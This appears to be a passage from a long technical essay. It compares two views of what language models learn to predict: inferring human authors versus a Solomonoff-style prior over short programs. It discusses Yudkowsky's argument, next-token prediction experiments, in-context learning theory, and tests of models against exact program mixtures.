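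Zenil and colleagues point out that the training objective, log loss, rewards a match with the data, whatever their source, and does not list programs or weight them by length. They accept that a network could still learn to weight programs this way, but none of the 26 trained models they measured passed their test for it. A preference for short programs would have to come from the data, the architecture or the way training searches for parameters, and Wan and Mei's theorem does not cover any of these.

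### Authors are computable too

Defenders of the program view can reasonably reply to the author-inference view that Solomonoff's sum already includes authors. If a computer could in principle reproduce the probabilities of what a person writes, the sum includes a program that does so. The same holds for the whole mixture of authors. This requires only that such a program exists, even if nobody could write it.

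Let K(m) be the length of the shortest program that turns coin flips into text with the probabilities m(x). A random input begins with that program with probability 2^(−K(m)). When it does, the output begins with *x* with probability m(x). This is only one of the ways in which the computer can come to produce *x*, so

M(x) ≥ c × 2^(−K(m)) × m(x)

where *c* is a constant that depends on the choice of computer but not on *x* or *m*. Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

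−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ m(x) + K(m) + constant

The term on the left is the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor on the text, since its ratios for successive tokens multiply to M(x). The first term on the right is the total loss of a predictor given the author mixture at the start. The total loss of Solomonoff's predictor is therefore at most about K(m) bits higher, however long the text is. The inequality has the same form as the earlier one for a mixture of authors, with 2^(−K(m)) in place of p(a).

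The author mixture has no such guarantee relative to Solomonoff's predictor. If no author would write a certain sequence of digits, the mixture may lose far more bits on it than the length of the shortest program that generates it. Solomonoff's predictor can thus handle both human and mechanical text, with a fixed extra loss in bits.

The program mixture can also give authors roughly the right relative weights, because once a program contains *m*, specifying an author whose share of *m* is p(a) takes only about log₂(1 ÷ p(a)) more bits. The program view is therefore compatible with the claim that a good predictor of human text infers its authors. The two views differ in what else they give weight to in the prior, and how much.

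Nobody knows K(m), but it must be large, because the program has to capture what people know and how they write. Suppose it is 10 billion bits. For a single document of 1,000 tokens, the bound then allows 10 million extra bits per token, which is too loose to be useful. Young and Witbrock suggest treating a model's entire training corpus as the beginning of the sequence. Over a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the same 10 billion bits average only 0.001 extra bits per token.

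### Why long-run agreement leaves room for differences

The bound limits the total extra loss but not where in the text it falls, so all of it could fall in the first few lines. If one explanation's program is 10 bits shorter than another's, that explanation starts with 1,024 times the weight, and a short text may not contain enough evidence to reverse this.

The choice of computer matters for the same reason. Changing it alters the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. This difference becomes negligible over a long sequence but can determine the prediction after a few lines. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, sampling programs from any computable distribution that gives every program some chance yields exactly the Solomonoff prior of some other universal computer. They chose a distribution that made interesting programs 137 times more common in their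 data. Someone could also choose one that favors programs that write like people.

Trained networks also only approximate the predictor they are supposed to match. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026), the network's total expected loss exceeds that of the ideal mixture by at most η bits. The network's additional prediction error, averaged over sources weighted by their prior, is then at most proportional to η. But on a single source *s*, this error can grow in proportion to η × 2^K(s), so every additional 10 bits of complexity K(s) multiply the possible error by about a thousand.

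Li and Teng show how a network could have nearly the ideal average loss and still be useless after an unusual opening. They choose an opening that has a very small probability *q* under the mixture and replace the *N* predictions after it with coin flips. For binary sequences, this adds at most *q* × *N* bits to the expected loss. If the opening occurs once in a million sequences and 1,000 predictions are replaced, the expected loss rises by at most 0.001 bits.

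### A list in which every third answer is wrong

The two priors can disagree about a very ordinary text. Suppose a list of multiplication answers begins like this:

| Position | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 3 = 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 × 4 = 20 | Yes |
| 3 | 7 × 8 = 54 | No |
| 4 | 3 × 3 = 9 | Yes |
| 5 | 2 × 9 = 18 | Yes |
| 6 | 6 × 7 = 48 | No |
| 7 | 5 × 2 = 10 | Yes |
| 8 | 4 × 3 = 12 | Yes |
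| 9 | 8 × 6 = 46 | No |

The next three problems are 9 × 7, 2 × 4 and 3 × 2. One explanation is that every third answer is wrong. Another is that a learner who has trouble with harder products wrote the list. Suppose 9 × 7 is hard and the other two are easy, and this learner gets hard products wrong half the time and easy ones 2% of the time. If we ignore which wrong number appears, the learner would produce this pattern of right and wrong answers with probability 0.5³ × 0.98⁶ = 0.11. The rule would produce it with certainty, so the evidence favors the rule by about 9 to 1.

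For the author prior, suppose that learners like this one write 1,000 lists for every list in which someone deliberately makes every third answer wrong. After nine answers, the odds are still about 110 to 1 that a learner wrote the list. For the program prior, suppose that a program that prints correct products needs 20 more bits to make every third answer wrong, but 40 more to describe which products are hard and how often the learner gets each kind wrong. The 20-bit difference favors the rule by about a million to one before the first answer appears.

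| Prior | Probability that the answer to 9 × 7 is wrong | Probability that the answer to 3 × 2 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 50% | 3% |
| Programs | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

The disagreement can end quickly. If the list follows the rule, the next three answers bring the author-based predictor to nearly even odds between the rule and the learner. Three more of the same kind raise the probability of the rule to 99%. If the answer to 9 × 7 is wrong instead, the strict rule no longer fits. A program could treat this answer as an exception, but that would make it several bits longer. After enough exceptions, the learner becomes the shorter explanation and the program-based predictor switches to it.

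The 20 and 40 bits are invented, and a different computer could reverse the result. If its language had a built-in command for the mistakes that learners make, the learner might be the shorter explanation from the start. So anyone who predicts that a language model will favor the rule has to say which computer the model resembles. Even if a model did continue the rule, that would not by itself show that it has a program prior, because teachers and puzzle writers sometimes plant errors at regular intervals.

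The example also compares the priors before any training. A corpus with many lists by real learners would give a program-based predictor the same information about their mistakes, and the programs that explain this corpus would already describe those mistakes. Explaining one more learner's list would then take far fewer than 40 bits, and the two predictors might agree from the first line. After training, they are most likely to still differ on patterns that have very short programs but that almost nobody writes.

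## The view that predicting text takes more than modelling its authors

When a chemist reports a melting point, the number depends on the substance. A model of the chemist's training, opinions and style would help predict the wording of the sentence, but not the number. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) used cases like this to dispute a common argument that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. He argued that training rewards a model for predicting whatever determined the text, and that this can take more skill than writing the text did.

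### Text that is harder to predict than to write

His simplest case is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves, such as "8633, 89, 97". The writer only had to choose two primes and multiply them. A predictor that has seen 8633 has to find its factors, which is far harder when the numbers are large. If the primes came first, the predictor would only need to multiply.

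Suppose the writer picks primes of 300 digits at random, and the predictor has an exact model of how the writer makes the list but can't factor large numbers. It loses nearly 1,000 bits on the first prime of every line and almost nothing on the second, which it can get by division. In the mixture formula, p(a | text) is close to 1 for the right kind of author. All the difficulty is in computing p(next | a, text), which the formula takes as given. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT models to factor such numbers. He uses the list to show that a predictor may need abilities that the writer didn't need.

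Results sections and news stories are more ordinary cases. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of doctors who write down what happened to their patients. Predicting their notes takes a theory of the disease, which the doctors don't need in order to write them. Experts often can't predict results in their own fields. In *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark of experiments in the natural sciences, human experts predicted about 20% of the outcomes correctly and language models between 14% and 26%. A model that perfectly reproduced such an expert's expectations would get about 80% of the outcomes wrong, and to do better it would have to model the experiments better than the expert does.

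Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that by May 2026 AI systems were approaching the combined forecast of users of the forecasting website Metaculus, but were still far behind its professional forecasters. A base model predicting a news story has to assign probabilities to the next word at once, without first writing out its reasoning as a chatbot can.

Yudkowsky also points out that people may spend hours or days on a text, while a model has to predict each token in a fixed number of steps. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured how much work models can do without writing out their reasoning. They found that GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of answering questions that take a person about three minutes, and that the length of question models can answer at this rate has doubled roughly every year since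 2019. This is only a rough guide to Yudkowsky's case, because the words already on the page contain some of the author's work. But if a poet chose a rhyme first and then built the line towards it, the model has to find that rhyme without seeing the drafts.

Yudkowsky's most extreme case is a person who makes up nonsense words. He imagines a mind that has read everything this person ever posted and gives the next nonsense word a probability of 20%. The author does determine the text here, but to infer the author this well, the predictor would have to reconstruct the person's passing thoughts. A network of limited size would gain little from learning to do so, since hardly any text is like this.

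### What the argument establishes

Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if GPT models solved it by thinking as humans do. He points out that we don't use a process that behaves like flint to predict how a flint handaxe will chip. A network might likewise predict a person without running anything that resembles the person's thinking.

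One reviewer objected that the essay defends a weaker claim than its title makes. The essay shows that GPT models are trained on a prediction task, which nobody disputes, but not what kind of process they have learned. Another critic pointed out that we can infer little from a loss function about what a particular system will achieve. Defenders replied that the essay only addresses whether the objective stops rewarding improvement once a model reaches human level.

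Yudkowsky is right on that narrower question. The list of primes shows that the loss can keep falling after a predictor has matched every author. This is compatible with Andreas's claims C1 and C2, since a network could represent authors and use those representations while also encoding a lot of chemistry. Yudkowsky himself writes that a model has to capture what the writer was thinking, but he rejects the idea that the authors' abilities limit the abilities that training rewards.

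### People and models at next-token prediction

Models were already better than people at next-token prediction, the task they are trained on, before Yudkowsky wrote his essay. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, asked 60 people to guess web text one token at a time, showing them the correct token after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, their average accuracy was 29%. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same dataset, and even GPT-Neo-125M, with about a thousandth as many parameters, did better than every participant.

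Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses all scored between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliarity with tokens may explain part of the gap between people and models, which narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words.

People's log loss is harder to measure than their accuracy, because nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens. In a second experiment, 54 people instead saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, one from the original text and one generated by a small version of GPT-2. They rated how likely each candidate was to be the original. Their estimated loss was higher than the small GPT-2's. This result is less secure than the 29% accuracy figure, because some participants found the scoring hard to understand and all of them had only 11 levels of confidence to choose from.

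People nevertheless wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. It is easy to finish the sentence "I purchased a", but much harder to say how many times more likely "banana" is than "cassowary" (an example from Oh and Linzen's 2025 paper, *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*). The loss also depends on choices of punctuation and spelling that make little difference to a reader.

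Generating text also differs from the prediction test because the model has to continue from its own mistakes, while in the test, people wrote all the preceding text. A commenter on *GPTs are predictors not imitators* attributes this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and gives the example of chess commentary. If the model wrongly writes that the queen was captured, it continues as if this were true, and the text moves further from anything a chess book would contain. Models have since become much better at long texts, so this is not a fixed limit.

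Oh and Linzen attribute much of the models' advantage over people in predicting text to memory, so this advantage is not evidence that models understand authors, or the world, better than people do. Developers train models such as Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion words, while an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million by the age of 12. Models predict names such as Tupelo, the city where Elvis Presley was born, much better than readers do. They can also recall exact words from many pages earlier. Since about 2022, models that predict text better have matched human reading times less well, as we would expect if they increasingly rely on knowledge that readers lack.

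### Text without a single author

For much ordinary text, it is hard to say who the author is. A reporter drafts an article, an editor cuts half of it, and someone else writes the headline. In a translation, one person is responsible for the claims and another for most of the words. A committee's report may contain a sentence that no member would have written alone, chosen because it was the only wording they could all accept. To predict that sentence, a model would need to represent the members' disagreement.

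Other text has no author choosing what comes next. Someone wrote the program that produces a server's log, but whether the next line is an error message may depend on whether a disk is full.

AI-written text has become too common to treat as an exception. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The estimate is based on a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrects for errors made by the software that detects AI text. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since the start of 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the previous two years. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones.

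Bestvater, Smith and colleagues' *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) gives a lower estimate, reporting signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. The restriction to English doesn't explain the lower figure, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. But Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages that a single detector flagged, without correcting for its errors. They found signs of AI on more than a third of pages published after ChatGPT's release. The Pew Research Center, which published the study, notes that this figure covers only pages with a recorded date, about 10% to 15% of the total. The firm Graphite estimates that about half of new English-language articles have been primarily AI-generated since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

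These are shares of web pages, and developers filter their training data, so the shares there may differ. If 24% of the documents in a training set were AI-written, the earlier bound implies that a mixture would lose at most about 2 bits on each of them by not knowing in advance that it was AI-written. Recognizing this kind of source quickly would improve a model's predictions. It is less clear whether to call the source an author, since the words may depend on a user's request, the persona that the chatbot played, and a human editor's changes.

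### Widening the latent variables

Defenders of the author view can reply by letting the latent variable include more than the author. The latent context that Kong and colleagues draw for each document need not represent a person. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues take this idea furthest. They compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole procedure that turns events in the world into training text, including what people post online and how developers collect and filter it. They find it implausible that a capable model simulates only a single author, because what people write depends so much on their surroundings. They expect a model to represent parts of those surroundings in more detail the more directly those parts affect the text.

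If *w* stands for a state of the world together with the process that turned it into text, the formula becomes

p(next | text) = Σ_w p(next | w, text) × p(w | text)

This covers melting points, committees, server logs and chatbots, but it is too general. If *w* is the complete document, then p(next | w, text) is 1 for the word that the document contains at that point and 0 for every other word, and p(w | text) is the probability of each complete document given its beginning. The equation then holds for any language model, including one that only counts which word tends to follow which, so no observation of a model's output could contradict it.

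The view that predicting text means modelling its authors can be wrong only if it specifies which latent variables matter. Andreas's version does, because in his three-step model the world affects the text only through the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. The melting point fits this model, since the chemist believes what the instrument showed. But to predict that belief, a language model has to predict the instrument's reading, so p(B, D), the distribution over what writers believe and want, has to capture the chemistry. Andreas's version can therefore account for Yudkowsky's results sections, provided that modelling authors includes modelling whatever they have observed. Server logs and pages that a scanner garbled still don't fit, because there the world affects the words without going through anyone's beliefs.

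So the reply preserves the mathematics but not the original claim about authors. A widened view can still include a claim worth testing, for example that a network weights the processes behind text by how often they produce it. That claim would distinguish the widened view from the program view, which includes many of the same processes but gives more weight to those with short programs.

Adding context to the formula also doesn't reveal what the context was. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, divide the uncertainty that an utterance *U* leaves about the speaker's intended meaning *M* into two parts:

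H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The term H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty that remains even for a listener who knows the context *C*, and I(M; C | U) is the part that only the context can resolve. Cheng and Cotterell borrow an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" to mean that a coworker should bring one. Suppose that builders use the same shout equally often to warn of a falling slab, and that anyone on the site can tell which they mean. The shout alone then leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, all of which the context would resolve. A system given only the word can't be right more than half the time, even with unlimited training data. Earlier sentences, which Cheng and Cotterell count as part of the context, may help. Where they don't, a predictor can do no better than keep both situations in its sum.

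### A base model more capable than its authors

On the author view, a base model that could predict experiments better than any scientist whose work it had read would still normally write like one of those scientists. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a prompt about the present can't bring out a skill that no present author could plausibly have, because the model will predict a more ordinary document. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists, but when they added the name of a research group to the title, it wrote a report that claimed to present one. GPT-3.5 had been through post-training, so this is weak evidence about base models. The researchers also warn that a model might infer that the author is an AI if no human could plausibly have written the prompt.

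Yudkowsky could accept that the model would write like an ordinary scientist, since he compares a predictor to an actress who acts out a character's mistakes without being as error-prone herself. For text that reports facts, his argument differs from a narrow author view, on which the model knows only what its authors could have worked out. If training has produced the abilities that the loss rewards, the model should give high probabilities to correct results that no author could have predicted.

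Researchers could distinguish these predictions using a chemist's proposal and later paper on the same experiment. Suppose the proposal forecasts a melting point of 120°C and the paper reports 95°C. A model that knows only what chemists expect would favor 120°C in both documents, while the more capable model should favor 120°C in the proposal and 95°C in the paper. The widened author view also predicts this second result, because the chemist's beliefs changed between the two documents. Researchers would need experiments from after the model's training data ended, and a model that knows more than the experts. In *SciPredict*, models scored at most 26% and experts about 20%, which left only a small difference for such a test to detect.

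## Tests of whether the prior ranges over authors or programs

The author view and the program view both describe a predictor that starts with a prior over hidden sources and updates it as it reads. They differ in which sources get most of the prior probability. The earliest experiments tested only what the two views share, while more recent ones compare language models directly with mixtures of programs.

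### Inferring a concept from a prompt

GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", it rated "Polish" the most likely next word. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued that this ability comes from ordinary text prediction. To predict a biography well, a model has to infer that the text is a biography, and it can make the same inference from a list of examples.

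In their theory, each training document comes from a latent concept θ, which sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model. The ideal predictor is then the familiar mixture with θ in place of the author. A prompt made of examples is an odd document, though. In a biography, a nationality usually leads to an occupation, but in the prompt "German" leads to another name. Such jumps are improbable under every concept and could mislead the predictor. Xie and colleagues prove that its top answer still becomes optimal as the number of examples grows if, for every rival concept θ,

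Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

Here θ* is the concept behind the prompt. The left side sums how far θ's predictions diverge from the true ones over the tokens of one example. The right side is an upper bound on the misleading evidence from the way an example starts and from the separator between examples. When the condition holds, the weight of θ relative to θ* shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Longer examples help because they add terms to the left side. The proof assumes that θ* was among the training concepts and that the model has learned the training distribution exactly.

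Xie and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens, generated from five equally common concepts. In one setting with 64 examples per prompt, a 16-layer transformer answered 85% of prompts correctly and an LSTM answered 96%. When all the training documents came from one concept, extra examples in the prompt no longer helped. A transformer trained on all five concepts also failed on prompts from concepts missing from its training data, which is consistent with a prior that gives those concepts no weight.

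This supports the general claim that networks infer hidden sources, but a concept here could stand for an author, a topic or a small program that makes random choices. The five concepts were equally common and had the same form, so the experiment couldn't show whether a network favors sources that are common or sources that are simple.

### When the prior is wider than the training data

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) found that a network's prior can extend beyond the sources it was trained on. Each sequence contained up to 16 examples of one task, predicting a number from eight others. The number was a weighted sum of the eight plus noise, and the weights defined the task. The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks from a Gaussian distribution and trained transformers only on those.

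They could calculate two ideal predictors. The first assumes that the task is in the training set, and averages over the training tasks according to how well each fits the examples. The second, ridge regression, assumes that the task could be any draw from the Gaussian. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the effect of training on more data from the same tasks reversed, and now brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, even though the first predictor would have had a lower training loss.

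Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network was just unable to store so many tasks precisely. They blurred the first predictor's prior by replacing each task with a small cloud of similar ones, and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred predictor. They call its behavior non-Bayesian because it departs from the best predictor for the training tasks, but ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a wider prior. By analogy, a language model trained on enough authors might act as if its prior covered the population they came from, including people whose work was not in its training data.

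A later paper by Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, suggests why. They found the same two kinds of behavior in three settings, one of which was guessing the contents of urns from the balls drawn. At intermediate numbers of tasks, a network first generalized to new tasks, then lost this ability with longer training and relied on the tasks it had seen. The researchers explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorizing the tasks gives a lower training loss, but a predictor that lists thousands of tasks is more complex than one that describes the distribution they came from. They assume that training favors the simpler predictor until the network has seen enough data for that predictor's higher loss to outweigh its simplicity. A formula based on this assumption predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout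 training, using three adjustable parameters.

Training seems to favor simplicity in the predictor that the network learns, while Solomonoff's prior favors simplicity in the source of each text, so the preference seen in training doesn't by itself support the program view. A network could learn a simple description of a whole population of authors and then weight individual authors purely by how common they are.

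A prior may also have clusters. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024), regression tasks come in groups of similar tasks. The ideal predictor uses the first few examples mainly to identify the group, and later examples to learn the particular task. If the early examples point to the wrong group, its error rises before it falls. Lin and Lee also predicted that examples with wrong labels would do little harm at first, because they still identify a familiar task, but more harm as they accumulate and the model begins to learn the wrong labels. They observed this in Llama 2, GPT-4 and other language models. A text predictor might similarly recognize a kind of writer before adjusting to the individual, but it would behave much the same if the clusters were groups of related programs.

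### GPT-2 on the output of random programs

In 2025 a theoretical computer scientist spent a week trying to refute the program view. If language models approximate Solomonoff induction, they should predict the output of random programs reasonably well without special training. The researcher produced 10,000 binary sequences using Grau-Moya and colleagues' method of generating programs, gave each sequence to GPT-2 models of several sizes as comma-separated digits, and rescaled the models' probabilities for 0 and 1 to add up to one.

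GPT-2 was compared with a transformer trained on the output of such programs, though for only 52,000 steps instead of the original 500,000. It was also compared with Markov models, which predict each digit from the few digits before it, fitted to a separate set of 10,000 sequences. The specially trained transformer had a slightly lower loss than GPT-2. GPT-2 easily beat the Markov models, and basing their predictions on more of the preceding digits made little difference.

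The test could have counted against the program view but didn't. The result is weak evidence for that view, because GPT-2 could have done well for other reasons. Many short programs print a repeating pattern, and human writing also contains many repetitive tables, lists and refrains. A model that had learned to continue repetitions from human writing would predict much of the programs' output without giving any weight to programs as such.

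Zenil and colleagues make a similar point about compression and illustrate it with a small experiment. They picked 48 rules from a list of 11,250 that each generate a sequence of bits, and gave several predictors the first 16 bits of each sequence. A method that averages Markov models of different lengths had a far lower loss on the next bit than a small transformer trained on the same 16 bits (0.81 against 6.89). Yet both got only about 54% of the following 64 bits right, hardly better than chance, so good short-range prediction had not led to the rule. Predictors that searched the list of rules did better. The most accurate on average, which weighted all the matching rules equally, got 75% right, compared with 65% for one that favored rules with short programs.

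Larger GPT-2 models did not consistently beat smaller ones on the random programs. One possible reason is that a larger model has learned more about human text, so it starts with stronger expectations that random programs violate, and would need more digits to overcome them. The larger models did seem to have a slight advantage on long sequences, which is consistent with this explanation, but most sequences were short, so early digits dominated the average loss. The explanation is compatible with either view, because an author mixture would start with the wrong expectations about such data, and so would a program mixture that had already learned from the web.

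### Twenty-six models against a simple statistical code

A more demanding test needs a mixture of programs that someone can actually compute. Zenil and colleagues built one from 177,591 programs that print the digits 0, 1 and 2. Three print a single digit forever, 360 repeat a block of two to five digits, and the rest calculate each digit from the previous one or two. The measurement then had five steps:

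1. Give each program a length in bits. A program pays 1.58 bits for every digit it has to specify, plus a few bits to say what type of program it is. Printing "1" forever takes 3.58 bits and repeating "01" takes 6.17, while a rule based on the previous two digits takes 20.43.
2. Weight each program by 2^(−length). The simplest programs then have more than 100,000 times the weight of the most complex.
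3. Choose a simple rival. The Krichevsky–Trofimov code, or KT code, predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far, after adding half a count to each digit. After 0, 0, 1, it gives another 0 a probability of 2.5 ÷ 4.5, or 56%. It ignores order, so it never picks up a pattern such as 012012.
4. Have each language model predict sequences of digits, one digit per token. Keep only its probabilities for 0, 1 and 2, and rescale them to add up to one.
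5. Subtract the KT code's total loss from the model's, and record the sequence on which the model falls furthest behind.

The KT code is a benchmark because a mixture can include it alongside the programs. By the earlier inequality for a mixture of authors, a mixture that gives the code a weight of 10% can trail it by at most log₂(1 ÷ 0.10) = 3.32 bits on any sequence. Such a mixture can benefit from short programs when they fit, without ever falling far behind simple counting. The gap for Zenil and colleagues' own mixture came within a hundredth of a bit of the limit.

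The test covered 26 checkpoints (saved versions of models) with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. Some were the same model stored at different numerical precisions. All 26 exceeded the limit within 24 digits. The best trailed the KT code by 4.5 bits, the median by 36.5 and the worst by 128. The worst gap averages more than 5 bits per digit, so that model must have repeatedly given very low probabilities to the digit that came next.

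#### Does the gap stop growing?

The 3.32-bit limit depends entirely on the 10% weight. A mixture that gave the KT code a weight of one in 100 billion could trail it by about 36.5 bits, as the median model did. Solomonoff's predictor also has a limit, roughly the length of the shortest program for the KT code, which might be 40 bits. The gap after 24 digits therefore can't rule out a program prior. A gap that kept growing without limit would be much stronger evidence against one, since any mixture that includes the code can trail it by only a fixed amount.

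Zenil and colleagues followed six models for up to 256 digits. In three of them, the largest gaps levelled off from the 96th digit on, staying between 6.7 and 8.3 bits for a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters, between 7.2 and 7.7 for a Qwen3 base model, and between 12.0 and 13.1 for a Ministral base model. In the other three, the gap kept growing by a factor of roughly 1.2 to 1.5 each time the sequence doubled in length, though it could still reach a limit beyond 256 digits.

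The rescaling in step 4 is also a problem because it discards any probability a model assigned to tokens other than the three digits, which for one checkpoint was as much as 83%. The three models whose gaps settled lost the most probability this way, so their better results may partly reflect the rescaling.

Zenil and colleagues also report a result that makes failure harder to interpret. They trained a small network on sequences from the same class of programs, which is exactly the kind of source that the program view puts in the prior. The network trailed the KT code by 112.4 bits, and the gap was still growing. It probably failed because the test included sequences unlike anything those programs print, such as random digits. A mixture of the 177,591 programs without the KT code would do even worse on those sequences, because it would give most random sequences a probability of zero.

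#### Do models favor short programs?

Zenil and colleagues also compared each model's loss on a sequence with the length of the program that produces it, because the gap behind the KT code doesn't directly measure a preference for short programs. On their scale, 0 means that loss depends on program length as it does for the program mixture, and 1 means that it depends on length no more than it does for the KT code.

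The Qwen3.5 models fell from 1.42 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.08 at 27 billion, as if larger models came closer to the program mixture. The Gemma 4 models went the other way, from 0.70 to 1.63. Adding a space after each digit removed most of the Qwen trend and moved one Gemma model from 2.47 to −1.74. A preference for short programs should not depend on spaces, so these numbers are weak evidence about any such preference or about the effect of size.

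Zenil and colleagues also tested whether any weighting of the 177,591 programs could produce the models' predictions. They rejected this in 80 of 91 cases and attribute the other 11 to noise in how the software served the models. But any predictor that allows for sources other than these programs, including Solomonoff's, would fail this test.

### Comparing models with 86 million programs

Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, used a much larger class. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on a minimal computer and weighted them by length and, in some tasks, also by running time. This let them calculate the exact posterior for each puzzle. In some puzzles, a model was given a hidden program's output for several inputs and had to predict its output for another. In others,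 it was given the output one bit at a time and had to predict the next bit or the end of the output.

Models gave the correct answer up to 92% of the time, but their probabilities matched the program posterior poorly. For 45 of the 46 models whose probabilities were available, a trivial predictor that treats every step as a random choice between 0, 1 and "end" came closer to the posterior than the model did. Accuracy rose with model size, but closeness to the posterior showed no detectable trend.

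This doesn't mean that the models predicted badly, because Ozelim and Zenil had selected the puzzles to cover a range of lengths and difficulties, which made them atypical of the program prior. On the bit-by-bit puzzles, the program posterior predicted the actual outputs worse than the trivial predictor did, with a loss of 2.65 bits per symbol compared with 1.59. Most of the mismatch between the models and the posterior concerned when an output would end, which the selection had distorted. But even when they looked only at the choice between 0 and 1, 69 of 80 test runs were further from the posterior than the trivial predictor was. They told the models that a fixed program had produced the data, but didn't describe the computer or mention that shorter programs were more likely. A model that preferred programs that are short in Python, say, could therefore have done poorly.

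The models' mistakes are easier to interpret than the distances. Overall, 41% of the wrong answers were exact copies of an output shown earlier in the prompt, and the share was 70% after eight examples. Ozelim and Zenil also gave the models each puzzle again with the 0s and 1s swapped. A solver that had worked out the rule would swap the digits in its answer too, but the median model did so only 52% of the time. The models often seem to have imitated surface patterns in the examples without finding a program behind them.

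### What failing these tests shows

Together, the two studies are evidence against the claim that language models closely follow a prior that favors short programs, at least for the programs and prompts tested. They do not rule out a prior over programs based on a very different computer, or one that training on human text has already reshaped.

They also do not establish an author mixture, which might fail in the same way. Suppose that one in a million texts that begin with a digit consists of random digits. An author mixture could then trail the KT code by about 20 bits on random digits, far more than 3.32. The three models that settled did worst on random digits, with gaps of roughly 7 to 13 bits. Those gaps would fit an author mixture in which between 1 in 128 and 1 in 8,192 texts that begin with a digit are random, but they would fit equally well a program mixture that gave the KT code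 the same weight.

A model could also fail without having either prior. Ozelim and Zenil found that the models were about as far from the program posterior as simple predictors that count recent symbols. A network that relied on such counts, and copied earlier outputs when it could, would fail both tests without representing a program or a person. Researchers have tested only the program view this strictly, because nobody can calculate an exact posterior over web authors.

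### An experiment that would separate them

A better experiment would use texts on which a short rule and a typical human writer disagree, as in the earlier list of multiplication answers. Spelling offers a simple case. Suppose that a base model reads the results of a dictation, where each line gives a word and then what a pupil wrote. The first few lines show "recieve" for "receive", "freind" for "friend" and "wierd" for "weird". A pupil who spells badly might have written these. So might someone who followed the rule of swapping *i* and *e* wherever they are next to each other. The next word can tell them apart:

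| Next word | Swapping rule | Typical poor speller | Any misspelling will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| pie | pei | pie | Misspelled somehow |
| separate | separate | Often "seperate" | Misspelled somehow |
| cat | cat | cat | Misspelled somehow |

The last column controls for the possibility that the model has learned only that the words in this text are misspelled. Researchers would compare the probabilities the model assigns to the candidate spellings instead of letting it write freely. They would also use a base model, since post-training might have taught an assistant to correct mistakes.

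Researchers could then measure how much evidence the model needs before it adopts the rule. Suppose a poor speller swaps the "i" and "e" in words like "friend" half the time. Each swapped word adds 1 bit of evidence for the rule. If poor spellers are a million times as common as people who apply the rule mechanically, an author mixture gives the rule a probability of 0.1% after 10 such words, 51% after 20 and 89% after 23. A program mixture would give the rule the higher probability from the start if the rule were the shorter description.

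A single rule wouldn't settle the matter because, as with the multiplication list, a program mixture might already have learned such mistakes from its training data. Researchers would need many rules, and could fit the results to

words needed ≈ a × (extra length of the rule in bits) + b × log₂(how many times rarer the rule is)

For a program prior, *a* should be near 1 and *b* near 0, and for an author prior the reverse. Program lengths depend on the choice of computer, so researchers should fix several programming languages in advance and keep only the comparisons on which the languages roughly agree. They should also check that the model can apply each rule when a separate prompt states it, and drop any rule it can't apply, because failure on that rule would reflect the model's ability and not its prior.

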